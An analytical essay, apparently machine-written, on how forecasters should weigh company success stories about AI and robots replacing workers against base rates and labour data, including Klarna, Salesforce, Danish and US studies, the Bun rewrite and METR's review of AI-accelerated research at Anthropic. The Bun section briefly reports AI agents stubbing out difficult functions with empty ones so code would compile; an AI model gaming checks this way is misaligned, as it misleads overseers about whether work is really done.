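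Stories also stay in memory longer than statistics. In *Stories, Statistics, and Memory*, Graeber, Roth and Zimmermann (2024) gave people either a statistic about many product reviews or a description of a single review. After one day, the statistic's effect on their estimates had fallen by 73 percent and the story's by about a third. A forecaster who reads a regional study in March and a factory story in April should therefore write down the study's numbers. Graeber and colleagues also found that people remembered a statistic better if they had imagined a typical review to go with it.

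It is unclear how much reminders about selection help. *Mislearning from Censored Data* (2018) describes an experiment by Enke in which most people either ignored selection completely or corrected for it fully. The paper argues that clear reminders should make people less likely to ignore it. But participants in Lifchits and colleagues' experiment were swayed even though they had just acknowledged the selection.

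Forecasters can also react too little to a success story. *On Prior Confidence and Belief Updating* (2024) distinguishes base-rate neglect, in which people underweight their prior beliefs and so change their minds too much, from conservatism, in which they react too little to new information. A forecaster who has learned to distrust success stories could easily underreact to a randomly selected, audited success with a likelihood ratio of 10.

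### Starting from a base rate

The usual way to keep a vivid case from having too much influence is to start with a base rate and only then consider the case itself. A base rate is how often something has happened in a comparable group of past cases, called a reference class. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), a set of practice environments for AI forecasters, includes instructions to take this "outside view" first so that an unrepresentative story doesn't dominate the forecast.

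The best experimental evidence comes from forecasting tournaments that US intelligence agencies sponsored between 2011 and 2015. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, randomly assigned forecasters to a training course or to no training. The course took less than an hour and covered topics including base rates, averaging and common biases. It improved accuracy by 6 to 11 percent on the Brier score, which measures the squared difference between forecast probabilities and what happened. Chang and colleagues couldn't tell which parts of the course helped.

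Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*, studied the use of base rates by using software to detect comparison classes in forecasters' written explanations. The most accurate forecasters used comparison classes more often. This is only a correlation, and good forecasters probably have other good habits. Karvetski and colleagues also warn that insight into an unusual case can sometimes predict better than a crude comparison class.

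Reference class forecasting is a formal procedure in which a planner collects similar completed projects, finds the distribution of their results, and places the new project within it. Britain made the method mandatory for large public projects in 2003. Park (2021), in *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*, found that the average cost overrun was 5 percent on 39 British transport projects approved afterwards, compared with 38 percent in an earlier government review. On 68 American projects planned without the method, the average overrun was 8 percent, although American budgets are supposed to include a larger safety margin. When Park adjusted the British budgets to the American margin, the projects cost 5 percent less than budgeted.

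The comparison with the past is weaker than it looks because the earlier review covered 50 large public procurement projects rather than the same kind of transport project, and Park's data omit canceled projects. Planners can also reduce overruns just by asking for bigger budgets. Individual projects remained unpredictable under the method, with results ranging from 58 percent under budget to 176 percent over. A forecaster of labor displacement should likewise expect better forecasts on average but continued uncertainty about any one company.

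Choosing the reference class is difficult. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) quotes the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's observation that one event belongs to many classes, which give different probabilities. Conversable Economist's *Reference class forecasting an origin story from Daniel Kahneman* (2023) reports that Kahneman, the psychologist whose research inspired the method, thought the planning expert Bent Flyvbjerg would recommend using several classes and thinking harder if they give different answers.

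The evidence is mixed for a large factory that has just bought robots. Spanish adopters gained jobs relative to similar firms, while large Portuguese adopters cut hours sharply. Because the Spanish firms match the factory's technology and the Portuguese firms match its size, a sensible starting forecast would cover both a gain and a substantial loss. The factory's own announcement would do little to narrow that range.

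### Facts that change a story's weight

The most useful missing fact is usually how many sites tried the same thing. In the invented example, a success at one randomly chosen site raised the probability of high displacement from 20 to 71 percent. If the forecaster had checked 300 random sites and found only one success, the probability would have fallen from 20 to 14 percent, because about three successes would be expected in the high-displacement world.

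How the site was chosen matters almost as much. Forecasters can treat a site picked by lottery, or named publicly before anyone knew its results, much more like a random draw than one a company selected afterwards for a press release. Being the first site a company automated is not enough, because companies tend to start where conditions are best.

Total output shows whether machines took over the work or there was less work to do. Changying's published figures imply that output fell, so a forecaster who accepted them would have to explain that drop before attributing the lost jobs to robots. Company headcount, including contractors, shows whether the workers moved to other lines or to another employer's payroll. The headcount figures have to cover the same dates as the output figures.

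Whether automation lasts is easy to check, but someone has to follow up later. Many firms in Spain that adopted robots later stopped using them. An automated line that still runs with the same small staff after two or three years, a change of product and a few breakdowns is much better evidence than one that opened last month.

Replication can turn proof that automation is possible into evidence of how often it succeeds. Suppose a company installs the same machines at five more plants, chosen before anyone knows how they will perform. Each plant has a 50 percent chance of success in a high-displacement world and a 10 percent chance in a low-displacement one. If the plants' results are independent and three of the five succeed, the likelihood ratio is about 39, which raises a 20 percent probability of the high-displacement world to 91 percent. If none succeeds, that probability falls to about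 1 percent, even though the original story is still true.

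## Company claims about AI replacing staff, set against labor data

Most success stories about AI in offices leave out the same facts as the factory stories. But forecasters can check some of the claims, because several of the companies publish regular results, and economists in Denmark and the United States have payroll records for the years since ChatGPT was released in November 2022.

### Klarna's customer service assistant

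In February 2024 the Swedish payments company Klarna said that a chatbot built with OpenAI was doing the work of 700 full-time customer service agents. The chatbot handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, about two thirds of the total, according to Sacra's *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support*. That is about 3,300 a month per agent, or one every three minutes of an eight-hour day. People could keep up that pace only with simple questions or several chats at once, so 700 isn't obviously too high. But it is an estimate of how many agents Klarna would otherwise have needed, not a count of agents who left.

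Many of those agents probably wouldn't have been Klarna employees. The company outsources customer service work (Fortune, August 2024), so much of any job loss would have been among contractors' staff.

In its results for the fourth quarter of 2025, Klarna also reported that its own headcount had fallen 49 percent since the fourth quarter of 2022 while revenue had grown 104 percent, and it credited AI. The comparison starts more than a year before the chatbot's launch. Operating expenses fell only 8 percent, so expenses per remaining employee rose by about 80 percent. Without a breakdown of those expenses, a forecaster can't tell how much of the work went to software and how much to outside suppliers.

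Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, says the company shrinks by not replacing people who leave. Fortune (2026) reported in February that he expected to go from 3,000 employees to fewer than 2,000 by 2030 without layoffs, because about 20 percent leave each year. A company that loses 20 percent a year and hires nobody is 49 percent smaller after three years (1 − 0.8³ = 0.488), which is the fall Klarna reported. If attrition was that high throughout, a hiring freeze could have produced the entire decline. This fits Siemiatkowski's account, but it doesn't establish whether AI is why Klarna could manage without new staff. His 2030 forecast is less drastic than it sounds, since Klarna could replace about half of the people who leave and still get down to 2,000.

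GPA's *[Sweden] Klarna claims AI agent can do the work of 853 employees* (2025) reports that in November 2025 Siemiatkowski raised the claim about the chatbot to the work of 853 agents and put the savings at $60 million. That comes to roughly $45,000 per agent per year if he meant savings since the launch, or $70,000 if he meant one year's savings. The higher figure seems like a lot for outsourced customer service.

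Klarna has also brought some people back. In mid-2025, according to Sacra, Siemiatkowski said that humans would serve VIP customers while AI handled the easy questions. Later reports described Klarna recruiting its own customers as agents who log in when needed. These agents may not count as employees, so a forecaster who followed only Klarna's headcount could miss this partial reversal.

Investors were an important audience for these claims. In February 2024 Klarna was preparing to go public, and Fortune (2024) cited a Bloomberg report that the company wanted a $20 billion valuation. Klarna listed in New York in September 2025.

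### Salesforce's support staff

Marc Benioff, CEO of the software company Salesforce, said on a podcast in 2025 that AI agents had allowed it to cut its customer support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000. ITPro's *Salesforce CEO Marc Benioff says the company has cut 4,000 customer support* quotes him as saying that the AI had held about 1.5 million conversations with customers, and that about as many others had taken place over the same period. If people handled the others and the total was stable, AI took over about half of the conversations and support jobs fell by 44 percent, so these figures are consistent with each other, unlike Changying's.

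Salesforce's figures are hard to compare with Klarna's. Salesforce made the cut over eight months, according to Outlook Business' *AI Agents Replaced 4,000 Customer Support Jobs at Salesforce*. If the 1.5 million conversations took place in those months, Salesforce's AI handled about 47 a month for each job cut, compared with about 3,300 for each of Klarna's 700 agents. A fault in business software presumably takes much longer to resolve than a question about a payment. So a forecaster can't convert a number of AI conversations into a number of jobs without knowing what the conversations were about.

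The 4,000 jobs were about 5 percent of the 76,400 that Salesforce had in January 2025, and some of the people who held them stayed at the company. Benioff spoke of "rebalancing headcount", and Salesforce has published accounts of support engineers who moved to other roles, including one now in renewals. Fortune (2026) reported in May that engineering headcount was unchanged and that sales was still hiring. AlgeriaTech describes an August 2026 filing in which Salesforce reported cutting another 133 jobs, mostly in engineering, without mentioning AI. Those cuts don't contradict Benioff, because he was talking about different jobs.

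Benioff also had a commercial interest in the claim, because the AI agents he credited are a Salesforce product called Agentforce. He described Salesforce as the product's "customer zero".

### Procter & Gamble's plan for 2030

The consumer goods company Procter & Gamble is one of the largest recent cases. In November 2026 it said it would cut its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 percent by 2030 and named AI among the reasons, according to Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026).

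This is a plan, like the 1,000-robot factory that Changying announced in 2015. Spread over four years, the cut would shrink the workforce by about 5 to 9 percent a year, which the company might manage largely by not replacing people who leave. AI is "among the reasons" for the cut, but its share is unknown. If AI accounts for a quarter of a 25 percent cut, it will have eliminated about 6 percent of these jobs by 2030.

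### How often employers cite AI

The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas tracks the job cuts that US employers announce each month and the reasons they give. It has attributed 214,218 cuts to AI since 2023, two thirds of them in the first 11 months of 2026.

| Period | Cuts for which employers cited AI | Share of all announced cuts |
|---|---|---|
| January to November 2025 | 54,694 | 5% |
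| January to July 2026 | 112,713 | 24% |
| August and September 2026 | 7,423 | 8% |
| October 2026 | 1,265 | 3% |
| November 2026 | 20,992 | 28% |

A few big announcements dominate these totals. In May 2026 alone, employers cited AI for 38,579 cuts, according to CME Group. Procter & Gamble's plan probably explains most of the jump in November. Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*, gives 15,790 cuts that November for Ohio, where the company has its headquarters, compared with 1,380 a year earlier. If about 14,000 of those cuts were Procter & Gamble's and Challenger attributed all of them to AI, all other US employers together cited AI for only about 7,000, some of them probably at the insurer Allstate, which also cited AI.

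CME Group warns that the count doesn't separate immediate cuts from long-term ones, or layoffs from attrition. A job that Procter & Gamble leaves unfilled in 2029 may therefore already be counted in the total for November 2026. The count also omits jobs that companies cut in small batches, so it can be too low as well as too high.

Employers have cited AI for a rising share of announced job cuts, but total cuts have fallen. Employers announced 692,510 cuts in the first 11 months of 2026, down 41 percent from the year before. Much of that drop reflects unusually large government cuts in 2025, but the total excluding government still fell by about 23 percent. Employers cited AI for 142,393 of the 2026 cuts, which is fewer than the jobless claims in a single week. In early December, 24/7 Wall St.'s *P&G and Allstate tie job cuts to AI* (2026) reported 181,000 weekly claims, the lowest since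 1969. The unemployment rate was 4.1 percent in October, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026).

Since March 2025, New York has required companies that give the state notice of a mass layoff to indicate whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed, and to name the technology if it did. National Law Review reports that after about a year, more than 160 companies had filed notices and none had attributed layoffs to AI or automation. According to HR Grapevine's *WARN filings* (2026), those companies included Amazon, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, though all three have discussed adopting AI tools.

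If 2 percent of companies that lay people off would tick the box, the chance that none of 160 did so would be only 4 percent. At 1 percent, it would be 20 percent. The blank boxes are good evidence that few employers will officially blame AI. This could be because AI rarely causes mass layoffs or because employers don't want to admit it when it does. An employment lawyer quoted in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) said "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox" without clear guidance on what counts.

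Connecticut began requiring a similar disclosure in October 2026, and California will do so from July 2027, with a public summary every quarter. Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* notes that the California law does not change the size thresholds for notices. A company that shrinks by not hiring, as Klarna says it did, would not have to file anything.

### AI as an excuse

Critics suspect that companies blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway. A company may describe job cuts as "AI-driven" when software already does the work, when managers expect it to do so later, when the company is cutting staff to pay for AI, or when it has had a bad year. The press release could be the same in every case, but only the first case is direct evidence of displacement.

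Mark Ma, who studies how technology changes companies, and his colleagues examined hundreds of announcements of AI investments and AI-related layoffs by US public companies over five years. In Fortune's *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* (2026), he writes that the two kinds of announcement rose together, and that some companies seem to have laid people off before investing, to free up capital. AI caused those layoffs in a sense, but it had not taken over the work, so the companies may have to hire again if the investment disappoints.

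Companies that praise AI in public left the AI boxes blank on New York's form, which also supports the critics. The general state of the labor market supports them too. Elena Magrini, an economist at the labor data company Lightcast, says in Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) that the data don't show AI replacing workers en masse.

The Jerusalem Post's *The dirty trick behind the massive tech layoffs* cites a 10 percent rise in employment at firms that use AI intensively as proof that chief executives are making excuses when they blame AI for layoffs. But the growth may have started before the firms adopted AI, a problem that also affects the 10 percent growth figure for Spanish firms that bought robots.

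There is also evidence against the critics. If investors rewarded companies for blaming layoffs on AI, managers would have a strong reason to do it, but Ma found that the average share price reaction to these layoffs was close to zero. Shares in the payments company Block did jump, and managers might hope for a similar jump or prefer blaming AI to admitting weak sales. But if AI were such a convenient excuse, employers should use it often every month. In October 2026 they cited it for only 3 percent of the cuts they announced, and were much more likely to blame the economy.

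This evidence does not show what share of the 142,393 cuts would have happened without AI. A forecaster could reasonably treat the number as an upper limit on announced layoffs in which AI had already replaced the workers, since few employers seem to hide AI's role when talking to investors. That limit does not cover jobs that companies stopped filling without announcing it.

### Danish records of chatbot users

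*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) links AI chatbot adoption to administrative records, as the European studies did for robots. Humlum and Vestergaard worked with Statistics Denmark to survey people in 11 occupations that chatbots should affect early, including software developers, customer support specialists and office clerks. In late 2024, 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces responded. The paper compares the earnings and hours of adopters with those of similar non-adopters, before and after chatbots arrived.

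They found no effect on earnings or hours, and their estimates ruled out average effects larger than 2 percent two years after ChatGPT's launch. This held for workers who used chatbots every day and for workplaces that encouraged their use. Those workplaces also hired and lost people, including those early in their careers, at the same rates as other workplaces.

The work itself did change. Where employers encouraged chatbot use, provided their own chatbots and trained people to use them, 19 percent of workers said they saved more than an hour a day. Most users spent the saved time on other tasks. About 17 percent of users at workplaces with active programs had taken on entirely new tasks, such as checking the AI's output, compared with 8 percent elsewhere. These new tasks are examples of the reinstatement effect, though they are self-reported.

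The 2 percent limit comes from comparing workplaces with more and less chatbot use, so it does not rule out a larger effect from full adoption. About 40 percent of workers had used chatbots on the job where employers did nothing to promote them, and the share was nearly twice as high where employers encouraged their use. If effects grow in proportion to the share of users, a 2 percent difference between these workplaces would correspond to about 5 percent between a workplace where everyone uses chatbots and one where nobody does.

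Large cuts at a few workplaces can also have little effect on the average. If 3 percent of the adopting workplaces had cut their hours in half and the rest had changed nothing, average hours would have fallen by 1.5 percent, a drop too small for the study to rule out. Klarna's claims could therefore be entirely true without contradicting the Danish results.

### American payroll records of young workers

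The most recent large study looks less reassuring for young people. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from the payroll company ADP on between 3.5 and 5 million workers a month, up to June 2026. They divided occupations into five groups ranked by exposure to AI, meaning how far language models could help with or take over an occupation's tasks.

Among people aged 22 to 25, employment fell about 11 percent between November 2022 and June 2026 in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI, while it grew about 10 percent in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). That gap had been 15 percent in July 2025. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and the decline among young people was concentrated in occupations where people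 mostly use AI to automate tasks.

However, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no sign of widespread displacement. Employment across all ages grew about 4 percent in the most exposed fifth of occupations, compared with about 6 percent in the whole sample. They titled the summary published with the new version *No Widespread Displacement*.

The 19 percent gap can overstate job losses because it also grows when young workers move from exposed to less exposed occupations. Suppose each group of occupations employs 100 young people, and five who would have become programmers become nurses instead. The totals are now 95 and 105, a gap of nearly 10 percent, although just as many young people have jobs. Business stealing creates the same problem in studies of robots, where customers move between firms. These moves can't explain the whole gap, because total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the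 sample fell by about 2 percent while every older group grew.

The sample includes only companies that stayed with ADP throughout, so it leaves out new firms and those that closed, and it overrepresents large firms. The gap is smaller in national surveys. It also shrinks when the researchers adjust for how much education each occupation requires. That could mean that something other than AI has hurt young graduates, or that AI is good at what people learn in college, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's real effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe the gap but don't claim that AI caused it.

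### Surveys of managers

*90 Percent of Execs Say Oops, AI Didn't Help Productivity* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a survey in which more than 90 percent of executives said AI had had no impact on employment at their companies, and almost as many reported no impact on labor productivity. Humlum and Vestergaard cite similar results from Yotzov and colleagues, who found that many firms had adopted generative AI but few saw effects on employment.

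These surveys are a better guide to typical results than Klarna or Salesforce, but the share of firms reporting cuts can differ from the share of jobs lost. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found AI-related decreases in employment at 2 percent of US firms. If those firms employ 10 percent of workers and cut an average of 5 percent of their jobs, the loss would be 0.5 percent of all jobs, or 800,000 in a country with 160 million workers. Managers may also overlook an effect on hiring, because a team can stop asking for new graduates without anyone deciding to dismiss staff.

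### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Comparison | Data end | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humlum and Vestergaard | Chatbot adopters and non-adopters in 11 Danish occupations | December 2024 | Average effects above 2% ruled out |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Young Americans in more and less exposed occupations | June 2026 | 19% gap, mainly from less hiring |

The American study measures exposure to AI rather than adoption. A software developer whose employer bans chatbots gets the same exposure score as one who uses them all day, so the American gap includes the effects of anything else that has hurt exposed occupations since 2022. Humlum and Vestergaard's Danish study, which measures adoption, found the same decline in early-career employment, but it was no larger at workplaces that had adopted chatbots. This is the best evidence that something other than AI caused at least part of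 the decline.

Finding no difference between companies that adopted AI and those that didn't doesn't prove that AI had no effect on jobs. Adopters might have cut entry-level jobs while their competitors lost business and cut just as many. Companies that hadn't adopted AI might also have stopped hiring because they expected to need fewer people. But it would be quite a coincidence if either effect hid the differences in hiring, departures and wages all at once.

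Age and the type of job loss explain more of the disagreement. The American gap comes mainly from reduced hiring of young workers, so it barely appears in totals for all ages and does not appear in layoff counts. Dauth and colleagues found the same pattern with robots in Germany.

Interest rates are the most popular rival explanation. They rose sharply around the time ChatGPT appeared, and technology companies that had hired heavily when borrowing was cheap stopped doing so. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the employment gap remained when they excluded technology firms and computer occupations, and when they adjusted for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates. The gap also kept widening long after rates had peaked. Nor is it obvious why higher rates would hurt 23-year-olds in occupations where AI automates tasks but not those in occupations where it assists people. Interest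 rates may well have contributed early on, but they don't explain the last year of the data well. The pandemic is harder to dismiss, because employment in exposed and less exposed occupations was already diverging at times before ChatGPT.

Other American studies have mixed results. Using data through 2024, Johnston and Makridis found that employment rose in sectors more exposed to AI. Tucker found that hiring of young people fell in exposed industries, though some of that decline may have started before ChatGPT's release.

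Finally, the Danish records stop in December 2024, only ten months after Klarna's first announcement and before Salesforce's cuts. By then, companies had adopted AI mostly by giving staff chatbots, and few had used AI agents to take over whole processes. Effects on jobs could also take time to appear, as productivity gains did in McElheran and colleagues' study of US manufacturers. So the Danish result, though strong evidence about the first two years of chatbots, is much weaker evidence about 2026.

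### What the data can test so far

The records show that AI had not caused mass unemployment by late 2026, and that the 700 agents' worth of work in the Klarna story did not mean 700 fewer Klarna employees. Employment in the most exposed fifth of American occupations grew, so a forecaster who extrapolated from Klarna to expect exposed occupations in general to lose half their staff within three years would have been wrong by about 50 percentage points.

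Klarna's results support the narrower claim that a company can double its revenue with half the staff. The American payroll data support the claim that young people in exposed occupations have fallen behind, and the gap has widened steadily, which is a good reason to take AI seriously as a cause. A forecaster should probably give the payroll data more weight than any company announcement, and look for displacement in hiring before looking for it in layoffs.

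Nobody can yet test Procter & Gamble's plan, Klarna's target for 2030, or the boldest forecast. In 2025 Dario Amodei, the CEO of Anthropic, predicted that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10 to 20 percent within one to five years. An unemployment rate of 4.1 percent in October 2026 counts against the early end of that period, but the forecast runs until 2030. Danish records for 2025 and 2026 would be a much better test of how AI agents affect employment, particularly if researchers can identify the companies that used agents to replace whole processes.

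## When evidence from one company deserves more weight

Most of the reasons for discounting success stories come from research on industrial robots. AI differs from robots in ways that could make one company's results more informative, and a forecaster who ignores these differences could be slow to notice a real change.

### The case against discounting

Software spreads faster than machinery. To imitate Changying, a manufacturer has to buy robot arms, adapt them to its own products and find someone to install them. A company can often subscribe to the AI model behind another firm's success the same day, and when the developer improves the model, every subscriber can use the better version. So if a story about one adopter is true, thousands of other firms could already try the same thing.

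The same AI model is useful in many occupations. One that writes code can also, unlike a polishing robot, be used in an accounts department, and it can answer customers and summarize contracts.

AI is also improving so quickly that base rates go out of date. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) revisits a forecast she made that January, when the best model could succeed about half the time on software tasks that take a human engineer five hours. She expected that task length to reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, a newer model had already reached about 12 hours, though the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66. In November, her colleagues at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) that capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

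Official statistics arrive late. For example, the Danish records on chatbot users stop in December 2024. If the length of task that models can handle doubles every seven months, close to the trend Cotra describes, it grows more than tenfold in two years.

The evidence on adoption supports part of this case. Large EU firms were about twice as likely to use AI in 2025 as to have robots in 2018, even though robots had been available for decades. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calculates that the revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. Growth has been less even since then. Fortune (December 2026) reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier. That is less than half a percent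 of what American employers pay in wages, although a dollar spent on AI may do more than a dollar's worth of work.

Firms can subscribe to a model without changing how they work. When Danish workplaces gave their staff chatbots, hours and earnings stayed the same. Widespread adoption hasn't yet led to broad job losses either, since employment in the most exposed American occupations was still growing in 2026. Delays in statistics are a reason to widen a forecast rather than rely on press releases. Some good data do arrive within months, such as the American payroll records, which ran to June 2026.

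### The productivity J-curve

A subtler objection to discounting is that successful adoption may lower measured productivity at first. Suppose a firm has 100 workers who make 1,000 units a month. It takes ten of them off production to clean up data, redesign procedures and train colleagues to use AI. Output falls to 900 units while hours stay the same, so measured labor productivity drops 10 percent. The ten are building something valuable, but statisticians don't count it as output. Two years later, all 100 are back in production and make 1,200 units a month. Economists call this dip and later rise well above the old level the productivity J-curve, after its shape on a graph.

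McElheran and colleagues found early losses and later growth among US manufacturers, using Census Bureau data for 2017 and 2021, which fits this pattern. In the short run, plants that used industrial AI also had more unfinished goods on hand, bought more robots and cut staff. The productivity losses were concentrated in older businesses, and about a third of the loss at older plants came from abandoning structured methods of managing production.

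When nine in ten executives report no effect from AI, some of their companies may be at the bottom of the curve, so a forecaster would be wrong to conclude that AI doesn't work. The staff cuts also suggest that jobs can disappear before the productivity gains arrive.

The J-curve complicates the argument about fast copying, though, because the dip comes from reorganization, which each firm has to do for itself. People can also use the J-curve to excuse almost any poor result. When General Motors was losing money on its robots in 1986, someone could have said that the gains were on their way. Forecasters can't tell from one early reading whether a company is reorganizing or failing.

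### Two software rewrites

Programmers produced the most impressive AI success stories of 2026. Jarred Sumner created Bun, a popular tool for running JavaScript programs, and wanted to move it from the programming language Zig to Rust, which prevents many memory errors. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) reports that AI agents translated Bun's 535,496 lines of code in 11 days.

Line counts don't measure quality, but Sumner also reported test results. Bun's tests make over a million checks on most platforms. Because they are written in a third language, the same tests work on the old and new versions. The Rust version passed all of them on six platforms, and Sumner says nobody skipped or deleted a test. His team later found and fixed 19 faults that the rewrite had introduced. Sumner also wrote that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had been running on the new version since June.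 Willison (2026) provides some outside confirmation, since he looked inside his own copy of Claude Code and found a Bun version number that the project had not yet released.

Sumner supervised the work himself. He had written the first version of Bun, starting by porting another program from one language to another, so he was probably the best-qualified person for this job. He spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude and then monitored the agents, up to 64 at a time, for most of the 11 days. Early on, some of them overwrote one another's work. Others got the code to compile by replacing difficult functions with empty ones, until he changed their instructions.

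Sumner guessed that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. At 250 working days each, that is 750 days of work, or 68 times what one person works in 11 days. The guess may be low, because rewrites by hand often run late. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes how a nine-month estimate can turn into more than two years. But Sumner writes that his team would never have done the rewrite by hand and would have kept fixing bugs one at a time. The agents did work that nobody was going to be paid for, so the displacement effect was close to zero.

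In a May survey of AI users, METR (2026) separated gains in speed from gains in value, because people who use AI for extra tasks that weren't worth doing before can report an enormous speed-up but a much smaller gain in value.

GitHub's rewrite of the software behind its Copilot agent is similar. The figures come from *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, November 2026).

| | Bun | GitHub's Copilot agent |
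|---|---|---|
| Reported result | 535,496 lines of Zig translated in 11 days | Over 800,000 lines of Rust in about three and a half months |
| Supervisor | Bun's creator | One engineer, backed by a team |
| AI bill | About $165,000 at list prices | About $120,000 |
| Comparison | His guess of three engineers for a year | The engineer's guess of a whole team for a year or two |

Bun now has about 780,000 lines of Rust, so the two programs are about the same size, but GitHub took nearly ten times as long. A general rate of lines per day based on either story could be wrong by a factor of ten.

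Both companies also had a commercial interest in reporting success. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, and Sumner used an Anthropic model that was not yet on the market, while GitHub sells Copilot. Sumner did not expect his experiment to work, and outsiders would probably never have heard about it if it had failed after a week.

Neither project had a control group, and programmers can misjudge how much AI helps them. In a randomized trial that METR published in 2025, experienced developers took 19 percent longer on tasks when they could use AI, but believed it had made them 20 percent faster. The tools have improved so much since then that the slowdown is out of date, but the developers' error of about 40 points is still a good reason to distrust guesses like those in the table.

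The Bun rewrite deserves nearly full weight as proof that AI can translate a large program when an expert supervises and a thorough test suite exists. Other firms can subscribe to the same model, but many have neither the expert nor the tests.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Discounting company evidence is hardest to justify when forecasting AI research. If AI speeds up the development of better AI, the effects could reach every industry, but the evidence of this speedup is inside a few secretive companies.

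The most thorough outside check so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models.

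METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmark scores. Since October 2025 the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the data gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4.

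Inside access affected this estimate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, explains that someone who saw only Anthropic's public models could have argued that there had been a single jump and otherwise no change of pace, but the unreleased models made that hard to believe.

METR attributed perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI but said this estimate was substantially uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It also reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help.

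Readers can't check most of this evidence. Anthropic had the right to redact any nonpublic information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Anthropic also canceled a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR disclosed both facts, along with the fact that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that METR could lose future access if it criticized redactions.

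The assessment still counts as checked evidence and is far better than a press release. But readers have to trust METR's judgment much as they trust an auditor's, even though METR isn't bound by the audit profession's standards or subject to its penalties.

#### Public and private figures

Anthropic's public claim seems to have been too modest, whereas the public claims about Dongguan probably exaggerated what had happened. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's public risk report in August credited AI with speeding up research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. A private version, which METR read, gave a central estimate just under two and described a higher figure as plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its indicators.

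The factor of two matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold there. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early warning threshold. On November 10, in an amended filing for its planned share sale, Anthropic said it had met the threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed. Anthropic has incentives both to overstate and to understate its progress, because rapid progress attracts both investors and regulators.

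#### Surveys and lines of code

Anthropic's own measures of productivity are weaker evidence than METR's assessment. In May, METR (2026) criticized the company for relying on a staff survey in an earlier risk report, because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and people answer such surveys inaccurately. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked Anthropic to publish basic details, such as the question and how long people spent answering it.

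Counts of code need a similar correction. In July METR (2026) worked out what it would mean for researchers to produce eight times as much code as before. If coding used to take up a share β of their time and code output rises by a factor *M*, a standard economic model gives

gain in researchers' output = *M*^β

With *M* = 8 and β = 0.5, the gain is 2.83. It falls to between 2.33 and 2.66 if AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code. The true gain could be higher, since the formula assumes that AI helps only with code. It could also be lower, since AI may simply write longer programs.

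### Google DeepMind's contrary report

In October, while METR was still at Anthropic, Google DeepMind published its safety report on a new model, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). By contrast, the company found no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). People still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. The new model scored above the trend on an internal index of capabilities, and the company credited this to more compute and organizational investment.

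In an interview summarized by The News International on November 29, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior Google DeepMind executive, called recursive self-improvement (AI that helps build its successors) a major factor in recent gains. His statement and the safety report's could both be true if AI began to help much more that autumn, or if it contributed a lot without making overall progress faster than before. He may also have been speaking loosely. Forecasters should probably give the safety report more weight because it contains measurements, while an executive may use an interview to promote a product.

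One leading laboratory roughly doubled its pace and another measured no change, so a forecaster who read only about Anthropic would have missed half of the evidence. The estimate of 1.4 for all developers is a reasonable middle figure. However, METR points out that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than others, which would make the gap hard to interpret.

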